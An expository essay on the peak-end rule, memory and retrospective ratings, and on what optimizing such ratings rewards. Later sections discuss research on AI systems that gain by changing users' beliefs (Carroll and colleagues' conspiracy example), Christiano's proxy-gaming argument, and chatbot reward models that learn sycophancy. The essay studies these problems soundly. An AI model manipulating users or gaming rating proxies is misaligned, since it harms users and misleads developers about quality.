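Suppose that Jen's very happy years count as 9 and her mildly pleasant ones as 5, with 0 as neutral. (These numbers are invented.) The three rules then give the following scores:

| Rule | 30 very happy years | 60 very happy years | 30 very happy years, then 5 mildly pleasant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 270 | 540 | 295 |
| Average | 9 | 9 | 8.4 |
| Peak-end score | 9 | 9 | 7 |

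When a separate group judged each version, doubling the length of Jen's life made no difference to either rating, but adding the five pleasant years lowered both. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a miserable life as more desirable if some less miserable years were added at the end. A sum of the years predicts none of these results, but the average and the peak-end score both predict all of them, so the study doesn't show which of those two people were using.

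Forgetting can't explain this result, because the whole life fitted into a short description. A lack of comparisons can't explain it either, at least for the five extra years. Kahneman writes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that he urged the researchers to have the same people judge both versions, one straight after the other. He didn't believe that reasonable people would still call the longer life worse, but they did. With painful episodes, by contrast, people who see the long and short versions together nearly always choose the short one.

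One difference is that a reader may see the last five years as a decline, and may think a life that goes downhill is worse for that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether the shape of a life has value of its own, but someone who thinks it does can defend calling the shorter life more desirable. The answers about total happiness are much harder to defend, because five mildly pleasant years contain some happiness, and adding them can't reduce Jen's total. The reply that people were only describing intensity doesn't fit a question about an amount well, unless they took "total" to mean something like "typical".

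## What happens between the ending and the rating

The people who judged Jen's life read a few sentences that summarized all of it, but someone who rates a holiday or a hospital visit has to rely on memory. What they remember depends partly on how long ago the experience ended and what has happened since.

### Rating whatever comes to mind

People who see a list of words and then repeat as many as they can usually remember the last few well, which psychologists call the recency effect. They often remember the first few well too (the primacy effect), and they tend to remember an upsetting word wherever it appears. If people judge a past episode by the moments that come to mind most easily, their judgments will roughly follow the peak-end rule without any special rule about endings. The worst moment comes to mind because it is distinctive, and the last because it is recent.

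This explanation also predicts effects that the peak-end formula does not. An ending should lose some of its influence if people have to think about something else before giving the rating, and a vivid opening should sometimes count as much as an ending.

The main alternative is that people form their judgement during the episode and report it afterwards. Hastie and Park argued in 1986 that people do this when they know they will have to make a judgement. Several earlier studies had found little connection between what people remembered about someone and what they thought of that person.

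In *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2015) tested the memory explanation on people who knew they would have to give a rating. In the first of four experiments, 38 participants saw lists of six words, one word at a time. Three-quarters of the lists contained one unpleasant word, placed first, last or in the middle, and the other words were neutral. After each list, participants rated its pleasantness from 0 to 100, then typed the words that came most readily to mind.

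Participants gave lower ratings when the unpleasant word came first or last than when it came in the middle, and they also recalled it best in those positions. Ratings were lower still when participants recalled the word, especially if it was among the first two they typed. The table shows how much ratings differed from those for lists or stories with nothing unpleasant in them.

| Material | Participants | Unpleasant item recalled | Not recalled |
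|---|---|---|---|
| Six-word lists | 38 | −15.7 | −8.5 |
| Seven-word lists, surprise memory test | 113 | −10.3 | +0.3 |
| Six-word lists, half followed by a delay | 79 | −11.7 | −5.9 |
| Stories told in six slides | 74 | −23.5 | −14.7 |

In the second experiment, the memory test came as a surprise after the final list, so nobody had rehearsed the words for it while rating.

These differences are still correlations. A word that upset someone more than usual could have both lowered the rating and stuck in memory, without the memory influencing the rating. The third experiment is better evidence because it changed the memory directly. After half the lists, participants spent ten seconds typing every second letter of the alphabet from a given starting point before rating the list. The delay made them worse at recalling an unpleasant word that had come last, but not one that had come earlier.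 It also made their ratings of lists with an unpleasant ending milder, by about half a standard deviation, but hardly changed their ratings of the other lists. If participants had finished judging each list by the time it ended, the delay should have made no difference.

Memory contributes to the rating but perhaps doesn't determine all of it. In Aldrovandi and colleagues' first experiment, an unpleasant word lowered ratings by 8.5 points even when people failed to recall it, more than half the drop when they did recall it. People may have had the word in mind while rating and forgotten it a moment later. Or they may have formed an impression as they went along and then adjusted it for whatever they could still remember. The researchers say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

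Other researchers have found the same effect of a delay with different material. In *All's Eco‐Friendly That Ends Eco‐Friendly (If Remembered as Such)*, Sörqvist, Skog and colleagues (2025) had people on imaginary shopping trips choose between foods with green, yellow or red labels for environmental impact, then rate how environmentally friendly the whole trip had been. A trip that ended with a red-labelled choice got a lower rating than one that began with it. Doing sums between choices didn't change this, but a delay filled with another activity before the rating weakened the last item's influence on both memory and judgement. In Bhui's *Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load*, people picked their favourites from a sequence of artworks. A distracting task after the last piece reduced that piece's advantage, while distractions between pieces reduced the advantage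 of the first.

In the slide stories and the shopping trips, endings had extra influence but beginnings did not. Aldrovandi and colleagues suggest that people silently repeat the early words in a list of unrelated words but follow the general sense of a story. Most real experiences are more like stories, which could help explain why first moments have predicted overall ratings relatively poorly in research on the peak-end rule.

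### Do people use only what they can recall?

In Fredrickson and Kahneman's snapshot model, people judge an experience by a few moments they recall. *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation* (Mason, Brown and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar idea, that people judge an experience by averaging the parts of it they can recall.

Participants saw 32 sequences of seven two-digit numbers, each number standing for an amount in a made-up currency. After each sequence, they had 15 seconds to type the numbers they remembered. They also bid for another draw from the same sequence, in an auction where the best strategy was to bid what they thought the sequence was worth. For each bid, the researchers could compare two predictions, the average of the numbers the person recalled and the average of all seven numbers shown.

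Among the 33 people who completed every trial, the average of all seven numbers predicted bids far better, with odds of about four trillion to one in its favour. People were apparently using numbers they could no longer recall. Mason and colleagues classed only four people as relying mainly on recalled numbers. Six relied on the full set, and the other 23 seemed to use both.

When people bid before typing the numbers they recalled, the average of all seven numbers was the better predictor of their bids. When they typed the numbers first, the average of the recalled numbers did better, by about 11 to 1. Mason and colleagues suspect that recalling the numbers worked like seeing them again. If the same is true of real experiences, a hotel that asks guests to describe their stay before rating it may get a rating based largely on what they chose to describe.

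Participants in this experiment had unusually good reasons to use everything they had seen, because numbers are easy to average and they could earn more by estimating the average well. A patient recalling an hour of pain has no such incentive. But the experiment shows that people can use moments they have forgotten, which fits the evidence that the average of an experience often predicts its rating well and that endings add only a little.

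### A learning algorithm that prefers peaks

One way to use a moment without remembering it is to keep a running estimate and adjust it as each moment passes. Many programs in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where programs learn from rewards, do this. Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) found in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* that such a program can value a sequence with one very large reward above a sequence worth more overall.

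Their program learned to estimate the value of two paths, each ten steps long. The steady path paid 2 at every step, for a total of 20. The peak path paid 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing in between, for a total of 16. The program discounted later rewards by 5% per step, which gives correct values of

$$\text{steady: } 2\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^9) \approx 16.05$$

$$\text{peak: } 10 \times 0.95^2 + 6 \times 0.95^9 \approx 12.81$$

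The steady path is therefore better with or without the discount. Under some settings, though, the program learned a higher value for the peak path.

Veselý and colleagues attribute the mistake to how the program learns. At each step, it compares the reward it received with the reward it had predicted, and passes some of the difference back to earlier steps, so the starting point gets credit for later rewards. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back this credit reaches. The program then adjusts its neural network's weights in proportion to the difference, so an unexpected reward of 10 moves them much further than an unexpected reward of 2. Because every step shares the same weights, one big adjustment can also raise the estimate for the starting point too much.

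The program overvalued the peak path when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50. The mistake disappeared when Veselý and colleagues trained the network with RMSprop, a common method that scales each adjustment by the typical size of recent ones, so that a single large surprise moves the weights less.

The training formula in the paper suggests a duller explanation for at least part of the effect. It multiplies the squared error at step $t$ by $\lambda^t$, counting from zero. When λ is 0.3, the last of the ten steps counts only

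$$0.3^9 \approx 0.00002$$

times as much as the first. A program trained this way learns mainly from the early steps, and after three of them the peak path has paid 10 while the steady path has paid 6. It may have preferred the path that paid sooner, whether or not the reward came as a peak. Moving the large reward to the eighth step would help to separate the two explanations.

Veselý and colleagues also suggest that the peak-end rule in people may come from the same kind of learning. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it had no human participants and its small network went through 1,000 training episodes, whereas a patient may judge a single colonoscopy. It also provides no evidence about endings, because the final reward on the peak path never changed. In Mason and colleagues' number experiment, a running estimate that gave more weight to recent numbers predicted people's bids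 much worse than the plain average.

### Asking straight away or the next day

If ratings depend on what people can recall, the ratings should change as memories fade. Aldrovandi and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Montgomery and Unnava had people read about a holiday with good and bad incidents, such as an enjoyable festival and a bad sunburn. In immediate ratings, people preferred the version that got better as it went on, but after a delay they preferred the version that started well and got worse.

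Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, studied timing in nine experiments with 569 people in total. At an imaginary garage sale, participants opened boxes and saw the objects inside one at a time, learning what each was worth. According to Duke Today's *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it*, each box held 20 objects, mostly junk such as an old alarm clock, with a few more valuable ones, such as a nice lamp. Participants earned real money based on the boxes they chose.

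Every box had the same total value. The researchers varied only where the valuable objects were, grouping them at the beginning, middle or end, or spreading them evenly through the box.

When participants chose soon after opening the boxes, they strongly preferred those with the valuable objects at the beginning. They also overestimated what those boxes were worth. Every box was worth \$5, but in the first six experiments the average estimate for these boxes was 41 cents higher than for boxes with the valuable objects at the end, according to figures that Sinclair and colleagues published. Boxes with the valuable objects at the end did no better than boxes with them spread out, and the 4-cent difference between the two could easily be chance.

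This seems to contradict the memory explanation, which predicts that recent moments should count most just after an experience. But participants opened several boxes before judging any of them, so the last objects in most boxes were no longer recent. The later boxes may have had the same effect as the ten seconds of typing letters.

Participants overvalued the boxes with a good beginning, and they were also worse at remembering which objects in those boxes had been valuable. Their odds of correctly picking out a valuable object were about 43% lower than for boxes with a good ending. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that people attached the value to the whole box instead of to the objects inside it. That would explain both results, but it would also suggest that the people who overvalued a box most remembered its objects worst, and an additional analysis found no such relationship.

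Other participants made their choices the next day. They did not favour the boxes with a good beginning, and liked a box with a cluster of valuable objects equally well whether the cluster came at the beginning, middle or end. The difference in memory for the valuable objects had also disappeared.

People who waited overnight were less influenced by order, and Sinclair told Duke Today that they made "more rational choices". But they still preferred boxes with clusters, which was a mistake because the boxes with evenly spread objects were worth just as much. This looks like a peak effect without an end effect, because people cared that a box had contained a really good stretch but not when it came.

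In the final experiment, people who rated the boxes soon after opening them kept their preference for a good beginning. An early rating can apparently preserve an opinion that would otherwise have changed overnight, so whoever chooses when to ask has some influence over the answer and perhaps over later ones.

### Changing the memory after the experience is over

By the time people are asked to rate an experience, what they felt during it is fixed, but their memory of it can still change in two ways. They may come to believe something different about what happened, as when a child who rated an injection 5 out of 10 for pain later recalls a 2. Or they may remember the events as before but feel differently about them, as when the child still recalls a 5 but is now proud of having sat still.

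In *Postexperience Advertising Effects on Consumer Memory*, Braun (1999) had people taste orange juice and then showed some of them advertising for it. The advertising affected how they remembered the taste. Braun argues that people quickly forget where an impression came from, so words and images from the advertisement get mixed up with their own memories. On this account, the advertising makes people misremember what the juice was like. Motivation may also contribute, if people search their memories for whatever fits the opinion they would like to hold.

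Psychologists have tried to use the same malleability to help children who need repeated painful procedures. Most children remember pain accurately or as milder than they first reported, but up to a quarter remember it as worse, and these children tend to have more pain and distress the next time. In memory reframing, an adult talks to the child after the procedure, brings up anything good about it, corrects exaggerated memories and praises the child for coping. The corrections help the child recall the facts more accurately, while the praise mostly changes how the child evaluates the experience.

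*Parent–Child Reminiscing about Past Pain as a Preparatory Technique* identifies three randomized trials of reframing after needle procedures. In one, from 1999, Chen and colleagues followed 50 children with leukaemia, aged 3 to 18, through three lumbar punctures, in which a needle is inserted into the lower back to reach the spinal fluid. After the first puncture, half the children had a reframing session and the other half had the same amount of adult attention without it. Before the second puncture, the reframing group reported less distress and showed fewer physical signs of it. By the third, they were also less distressed during the procedure. The benefit lasted a week without further sessions.

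Here, a better memory of one procedure made the next one less distressing, so the children's experience improved, not just their rating of it. The finding isn't consistent, however. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Parent-Led Memory-Reframing Intervention* (Pavlova, Pirwani and colleagues, 2023) reports that the earlier reframing sessions made memories less negative but did not reduce anticipatory fear or overall distress. That summary doesn't fit the lumbar puncture results, and the other two trials did not measure distress at a later procedure.

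Pavlova and other colleagues then taught parents to do the reframing. In *Reframe the Pain*, a trial with young children having their tonsils out, those whose parents had learned the method later remembered their pain after surgery more accurately or as milder than it had been.

The 2023 trial tested this with COVID-19 vaccinations. It randomly assigned 74 children, with an average age of four and a half, to one of three groups. Parents in the first group received standard advice on managing needle pain. Parents in the second also received a pamphlet and a video about reframing, and parents in the third received all of this and talked with a trained instructor for about 16 minutes. The children rated their pain soon after the injection, recalled it about a week later and had a second injection about nine weeks after the first. Reframing made no significant difference to the pain they remembered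 or to the pain of the second injection.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers had planned to recruit 300 children, but most families had already been vaccinated and the funding ran out. With about 25 children in each group, the trial was likely to detect a difference between any two groups only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The gentler ending in the 2003 colonoscopy trial changed remembered discomfort by about a quarter of that. A single quick injection may also leave less to reframe than surgery does.

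The instructors told parents not to lie. If a child remembered being truly distressed, the parent was to acknowledge the distress and then talk about what had helped. An earlier experiment, reported by Bruck and colleagues in *I hardly cried when I got my shot* (1995), shows what can happen without that rule. Telling five-year-olds just after an injection that it hadn't hurt made no difference to what they reported a week later. About a year after the injection, the researchers visited the children several times and repeatedly told some of them that it hadn't hurt. Those children then reported less pain and crying than children who hadn't been told this. Misleading remarks about what the doctor and an assistant had done also led to more false reports of their actions.

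Sedatives can prevent a memory from forming at all, but they don't always do so. Chen, Zeltzer and colleagues (2000), in *Children's Memories for Painful Cancer Treatment Procedures*, tested the memories of 55 children with leukaemia a week after a lumbar puncture. Children who had taken oral midazolam (Versed) remembered about as much as those who had not. The study was too small to rule out a moderate loss of memory, and a larger dose or an injection might have had more effect.

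More recent experiments have used AI to plant false memories. In 2024, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked some of them questions about it, several of which were misleading. People questioned by a chatbot built on a large language model formed more than three times as many false memories as people who weren't questioned, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a survey. A week later, the number of false memories was unchanged. In a second experiment by some of the same researchers, 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same photographs or versions altered by AI. People who saw short AI-generated videos made from altered photographs had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. Both experiments measured what people believed they had seen. They did not test whether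 a chatbot could make someone remember a bad meal as a good one, which would also require changing how the person felt about it.

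## What maximizing a remembered rating would reward

Hotels, hospitals and AI developers often use retrospective ratings as a proxy for something harder to measure. Suppose their actual goal is for people to have a good total experience.

### Three evenings

Imagine an evening made up of ten equally long moments. A guest could rate each one from 0 (neutral) to 10 (extremely pleasant), and the host can provide one of three evenings:

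- Evening A is a steady 6 throughout.
- Evening B ends with a 10, and the other nine moments share 50 points, or about 5.6 each.
- Evening C also ends with a 10, but the other nine moments are only 3 each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total experience | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Peak-end score, equal weights | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed score (60% average, 20% peak, 20% end) | 6 | 7.6 | 6.22 |

The peak-end rule gives B and C the same perfect score of 10, although C has 23 fewer points of enjoyment. C would still score 10 if its first nine moments were all 0.

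On its own, the peak-end rule exaggerates the danger, because the average of an experience usually predicts people's ratings at least as well as the peak and the ending do. The mixed score allows for this. For C, it is

$$0.6 \times 3.7 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 10 = 6.22$$

so C still narrowly beats A. If the average has a share $m$ of the weight, C scores $3.7m + 10(1 - m)$, which drops below 6 once $m$ is more than $4/6.3$, or about 63%. The four-week happiness data from Scharbert and colleagues imply a share of about two-thirds, which would put C slightly behind A.

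That is only limited reassurance, because C is one arbitrary evening. A host who made its nine dull moments slightly less dull could beat A's rating again. The next table keeps the last moment at 10 and shows how low the other nine could go before the guest's rating fell to A's 6.

| Weight on the average | Each of the other nine moments | Total experience |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.6 | 33 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 50 |
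| 90% | 5.1 | 56 |
| 100% | 5.6 | 60 |

Giving the average more weight shrinks the possible loss, but the loss disappears only at 100%.

With 60% of the weight on the average, an extra point in an ordinary moment raises the rating by 0.06. An extra point in the last moment, if it is also the best one, raises it by 0.46, so a host with a limited budget would spend it on the ending first. Once the ending reaches 10, only the other moments can raise the rating further. A host with unlimited resources would therefore make all ten moments a 10, which also gives the highest possible total. Maximizing the rating conflicts with maximizing the total experience when good ordinary moments cost money or make the ending less impressive.

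### Services designed to leave a good memory

Good ordinary moments can make an ending less impressive because people get used to them. In *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016) worked out how a business should order and time the parts of a service to satisfy customers. They assume that customers acclimate, so each part feels good or bad compared with what came before it, and that memories fade, so recent feelings count most.

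The formulas appear in a later chapter, Roels (2019), *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services*. In the simplest version, a customer who gets service of level $x_t$ and has become used to level $r_t$ feels the difference:

$$u_t = x_t - r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = \alpha x_t + (1 - \alpha) r_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is how quickly the customer gets used to a new level. The total experience is the sum of these feelings. The remembered experience is the same sum with older feelings shrunk by a factor $\delta$ for every period that has passed since:

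$$\text{remembered} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^{\,T-t} u_t$$

Roels deliberately avoids the peak-end rule here. Under that rule, any order of the same activities would be equally satisfying as long as the ending was the same, so it would give a concert planner little help in ordering the pieces before the last one.

The table applies the formulas to invented services, each with five parts. Both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are one half, and the customer starts out used to a level of 0.

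| Service levels, in order | What the customer feels | Total | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, 0.31 | 9.69 | 1.56 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | 8.06 | 3.56 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 3, 0.5, −0.75, 2.63, 2.31 | 7.69 | 3.69 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 4.06 | 5.94 | 4.31 |

The second and third services contain the same five parts. Building up steadily gives the best total of any order, so saving the best for last improves the experience as well as the memory of it. But a dip in the middle leaves a slightly better memory, because by the end the customer has half forgotten the disappointment and the recovery is still fresh.

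The first and last rows are more worrying, because cutting four of the five parts from excellent to poor lowers the total by 39% but nearly triples the remembered value. Roels similarly concludes that striving for outstanding service in every part can be counterproductive as well as expensive.

Das Gupta and colleagues find that a short service should improve steadily and spend most of its time on the best parts. A long service should start well, get worse and then finish strongly, spending most of its time on the *worst* parts so that the improvement at the end is steep. A customer who judged the service by adding up its moments would presumably want the time divided differently.

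Li, Dai and Qi (2021), in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*, let the business choose which activities to include as well as their order. For a short service, it should choose the best ones available. For a long service, it may do better with a mixture of the best and the worst, skipping those in between, because the bad ones provide contrast. If all activities are equally memorable, the switch comes when the service is longer than

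$$T_0 = \frac{\ln \omega - \ln \alpha}{\omega - \alpha}$$

where $\omega$ is the rate at which customers forget and $\alpha$ is again the rate at which they acclimate. With hourly rates of 0.5 and 0.2, that is about three hours. Li and colleagues also show that if the best activity is more memorable than the rest, it may belong in the middle, next to a low point.

These recommendations depend heavily on the model's psychological assumptions. *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences Under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast* instead assumes that enjoying one activity puts people in a better mood for the next. It finds signs of both this carry-over and the opposing effect of contrast in data on films, books, tourist attractions and restaurants. With carry-over, the best activity may belong at the beginning, where it improves everything after it. A business that followed this advice would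 have less reason to make the early parts dull.

Roels also assumes that customers stay until the end and that the business controls the order. These assumptions are realistic for a dental procedure or a guided tour, but many people would walk out of a service that went 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 before reaching the 5. Roels calls for experiments to estimate how quickly people acclimate and forget, so the models show what would follow if memory worked in certain ways and don't establish how much a real business could gain.

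Some of the chapter's advice goes beyond arranging the service. If customers judge quality by comparing their satisfaction with what they expected, a business with captive customers may benefit from lowering their expectations. Where customers choose their own route, as in a theme park or on a website, Roels suggests guiding them towards the sequence that will leave them most satisfied afterwards, which may not be the one they would have chosen beforehand.

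Cohen-Hillel, Panchamgam and Perakis (2023), in *High-Low Promotion Policies for Peak-End Demand Models*, planned promotions using a peak-end model of how past prices affect demand. In tests on data from large retailers, their method raised revenue by an average of 5.1% to 15.6% compared with the retailers' existing practices. This suggests that a company can earn more by using a simple model of what customers remember, although some of the gain may come from planning promotions more carefully in general, and revenue is a different goal from satisfaction.

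### Other ways to raise the rating

An optimizer can change the moments as well as their order. The next table uses the mixed score from the three evenings and shows unpleasant moments as negative numbers.

| Change | Rating | Total experience |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the ending: ten 6s, with the last raised to 10 | 6 → 7.8 | 60 → 64 |
| Create one high point: ten 6s, with the fourth raised to 10 | 6 → 7.0 | 60 → 64 |
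| Add a milder tail: ten moments at −8, then two more at −4 | −8 → −6.8 | −80 → −88 |
| Stop sooner: six 6s, a 9 and three 5s, cut short after the 9 | 6.4 → 7.5 | 60 → 45 |

Improving the ending or creating a high point makes the experience better here, though the same good moment raises the rating more if it comes last. Adding a milder ending to a painful experience, as in the cold-water experiment, leaves the person worse off. Ending the evening sooner removes three pleasant moments but leaves a better memory of it. An optimizer could also prolong a poor evening until something good happened.

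A single high point can have a lasting effect if people keep choosing between the same options. Mitsokapas and Harris (2021), in *Decision-making with distorted memory*, modelled a person who repeatedly picks one of two options and remembers only the best result from each. The person usually picks the option with the better remembered result. Picking that option more often gives it more chances to produce an even better result, so an early lead can sustain itself, even for the option that is worse on average.

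In one version of the model, small pleasures are common and large ones are rare, and the best of $X$ tries is roughly the option's average times $\ln X$. After 1,000 visits, a restaurant with an average of 1 would have a remembered best of about 6.9, while one twice as good on average but visited only ten times would have about 4.6. Choosing at random some of the time helps people escape the worse option, and Mitsokapas and Harris find an ideal amount of randomness for this version. A company that wanted to keep its customers would instead want to make sure they had one spectacular success early on.

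An optimizer could also raise ratings by choosing when to ask. An app could request a rating just after its user has succeeded at something, so that the success is the most recent moment and may feel like the end of an episode. A company whose service starts well and then declines would get a better rating by asking soon afterwards, if people judge it as they judged the boxes in the garage-sale experiments, where the advantage of a good beginning had disappeared by the next day. An optimizer could even try to change the memory after the experience was over, since advertising and misleading questions can alter what people recall.

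### Changing the person who judges

All of these methods leave the person's standards unchanged. An optimizer that has enough contact with someone might also change what they want or believe, so that they approve of what it did.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this possibility mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model an AI system that acts in a series of steps and a person whose "cognitive state" can change along the way. This state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times, and the system's designer has to decide which scores count.

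In one example, the system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores each exposure −100. But a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each exposure +100. Doing nothing leaves Bob unchanged and scores 0. The table shows the system's score for exposing him at every step.

| Whose scores count | After one step | After three steps |
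|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +300 |

Carroll and colleagues call the last of these objectives "final reward". It is the closest to a retrospective rating, because the person judges everything by the standards they have at the end. It is also the easiest to exploit. Converting Bob raises the reward within a single step, because his earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people compare answers after reading them.

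Bob's final judgement gives every step equal weight, so peak-end memory does not contribute to this problem. The problem would remain even if people remembered their experiences perfectly.

Momentary ratings are also vulnerable, because asking Bob at every step makes converting him less attractive only for a while. The system loses 100 points when he initially objects, but from the third step its total is higher than if it had not converted him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for cases where a person can be in one of two states and the change is permanent. If the average score available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score higher by changing the person.

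Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another of their examples, clickbait gets a good reaction at first but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that considers only the next reaction will keep choosing clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. A system that uses the person's original standards will try to keep Bob believing in conspiracy theories if he already believes in them when it first interacts with him. It can also push people into lives they come to dislike. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, wants above all to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then to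 remain one.

The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if every version of the person that could result would rate its behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. This prevents the system from converting Bob, but also from doing anything else in his case, so a system built this way might often be useless.

Changing someone's standards isn't always wrong. Education and therapy often do it, and the people who go through them are often glad. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's example could describe a welcome change with a different story and the same numbers. The mathematics can be used to identify when a system has an incentive to influence people, but somebody still has to judge whether the influence is acceptable. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

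### Reported satisfaction and a good life

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) makes a broader argument about proxies, contrasting goals that are easy to measure with goals that are not. One example is improving someone's reported life satisfaction versus actually helping them live a good life.

An optimizer can raise people's reports by trial and error, trying many actions and repeating those that are followed by higher reports. This doesn't work for making their lives go well, because no quick result shows whether a life is going well. Somebody has to understand what they are doing and why it should help. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well these two goals can be pursued, since it can test far more strategies than people can.

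The three evenings help explain why the amount of searching matters. A hotel that tries two breakfasts and keeps the one with better ratings has probably found the better breakfast. An optimizer that compares millions of combinations of prices, activities, endings and survey times is much more likely to find something like C, or a way of asking that raises ratings without changing the stay. It can do this without understanding memory or intending to deceive, because it keeps whatever scores well.

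People can respond by improving the measure, and Christiano expects this to work for a while. A hotel, for example, could start asking guests about the middle of their stay. But he fears that the systems will eventually become too complicated for people to correct in this way, so that the corrections themselves come to depend on trial and error and on other easily measured goals. The psychology of the peak-end rule can't confirm this forecast about a whole society, but it does give a specific reason to expect reported satisfaction to differ from lived experience, even when everybody answers honestly.

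A good life may also involve more than pleasant moments, so an optimizer with a perfect record of someone's total experience could still be maximizing a proxy for how good that person's life is.

### When raising the rating does no harm

Peaks and endings are real parts of an experience, so it may seem odd to call improving them cheating. The guest at evening C did have a wonderful final moment. Such improvements are often unobjectionable. A friendlier goodbye at a hotel, for example, does the guest no harm.

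Improving the ending can leave the guest worse off if it makes the rest of the evening worse. Raising the last of ten moments from 6 to 10 adds four points to the total, so the evening is still better overall if the other nine moments each drop by less than 0.44 points. But with 60% of the weight on the average, the rating stays above its original level until those moments each drop by about 3.4 points. If the drop is between those two figures, the host gets a higher rating even though the guest has a worse evening overall.

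A memory may also have value in itself, because people enjoy looking back on a good holiday and that pleasure is part of the total enjoyment it gave them. Evening C is 23 points short of evening A, so a guest would need to get at least 23 points more pleasure from remembering C than from remembering A to make up the difference. That is conceivable for a wedding but very unlikely for a phone call to a bank.

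It is harder to say when influencing the judge is harmless. One reasonable test is whether the person would approve of the influence both before and after it. Taking a course on classical music to enjoy concerts more would easily pass, but Bob's case would not. The test also rules out some changes that people resist at first and are later grateful for.

It also matters whether people can leave and whether they know what they are getting. A diner who is bored by the first three courses can go home, so the restaurant has a reason to keep them decent. A patient halfway through a procedure can't easily leave. A person who remembers evening C as better than evening A will go back to the same host.

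## AI systems trained on users' ratings

A chatbot developer is in a similar position to the host of the three evenings. The developer wants conversations to go well for users, and has millions of ratings that they gave at moments they chose. Several companies have trained chatbots on such ratings, and some have published what went wrong.

### How a thumbs-up becomes a training signal

Users leave most replies unrated, so a developer can't wait for a verdict on every reply during training. Instead, it trains a second model to predict the verdict. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The predictor takes in the conversation so far and a reply, and outputs the probability $p$ that the user will give that reply a thumbs-up. Training adjusts it to reduce the penalty

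$$-\left[s \ln p + (1-s)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

where $s$ is 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. If the predictor put the chance at 10%, the penalty is 2.3 when a thumbs-up arrives and only 0.1 when it doesn't.

The developer can then use the prediction as a reward. The chatbot writes several replies to the same message, the predictor scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Users don't have to see these replies. But the chatbot is learning to produce replies that the predictor scores highly, and those scores are only as reliable as the patterns the predictor found in past clicks.

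A thumbs-up is attached to a single reply, like a momentary rating, but a user who clicks it after getting what they came for may be judging the whole conversation.

### Thumbs-ups and goodbyes

In a small study at Meta, the thumbs-up predictor and a model trained on paid annotators' judgements largely agreed about which versions of the chatbot were better. Nie and colleagues still concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as a direct reward, because they had learned patterns that have little to do with the quality of a reply.

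One of these patterns is that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, compliments and good-nights are common. A predictor can therefore score replies highly for their pleasantries rather than their quality. If users approve 20% of goodbye replies and 2% of all others (invented figures), making ordinary replies sound more like goodbyes is an easy way to raise the predicted rating. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They give no figures for how strongly thumbs-ups cluster at the end.

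This clustering is in the timing of ratings, and may occur simply because people wait to rate until they have their answer. It is easy to confuse with the peak-end rule, which describes which moments influence the rating people give.

The timing of ratings also hid the value of earlier replies. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question, then approved the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor rated wordy answers above questions. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could do well simply by identifying the type of conversation. It also relied too much on how satisfied the user seemed before the reply.

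Other researchers have asked people to rate whole conversations, which comes closer to a retrospective rating. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) used a regression to predict the final rating from the ratings of individual turns, and later turns tended to get larger weights. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), a successful suggestion in the final turn counted for more than one in an earlier turn.

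The start of a conversation may affect how people feel afterwards more than its end does. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) related changes in people's happiness to how far the sentiment of their own messages differed from a model's prediction. The first difference had a weight of 2.20, the last 0.97 and those in the middle 0.55, which was not clearly different from zero. For a chatbot trained to leave people happy, a good opening might therefore help more than a good ending.

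### What Meta did instead

Meta's main reward came from annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. A preference model learned to give each reply a score $r$ so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

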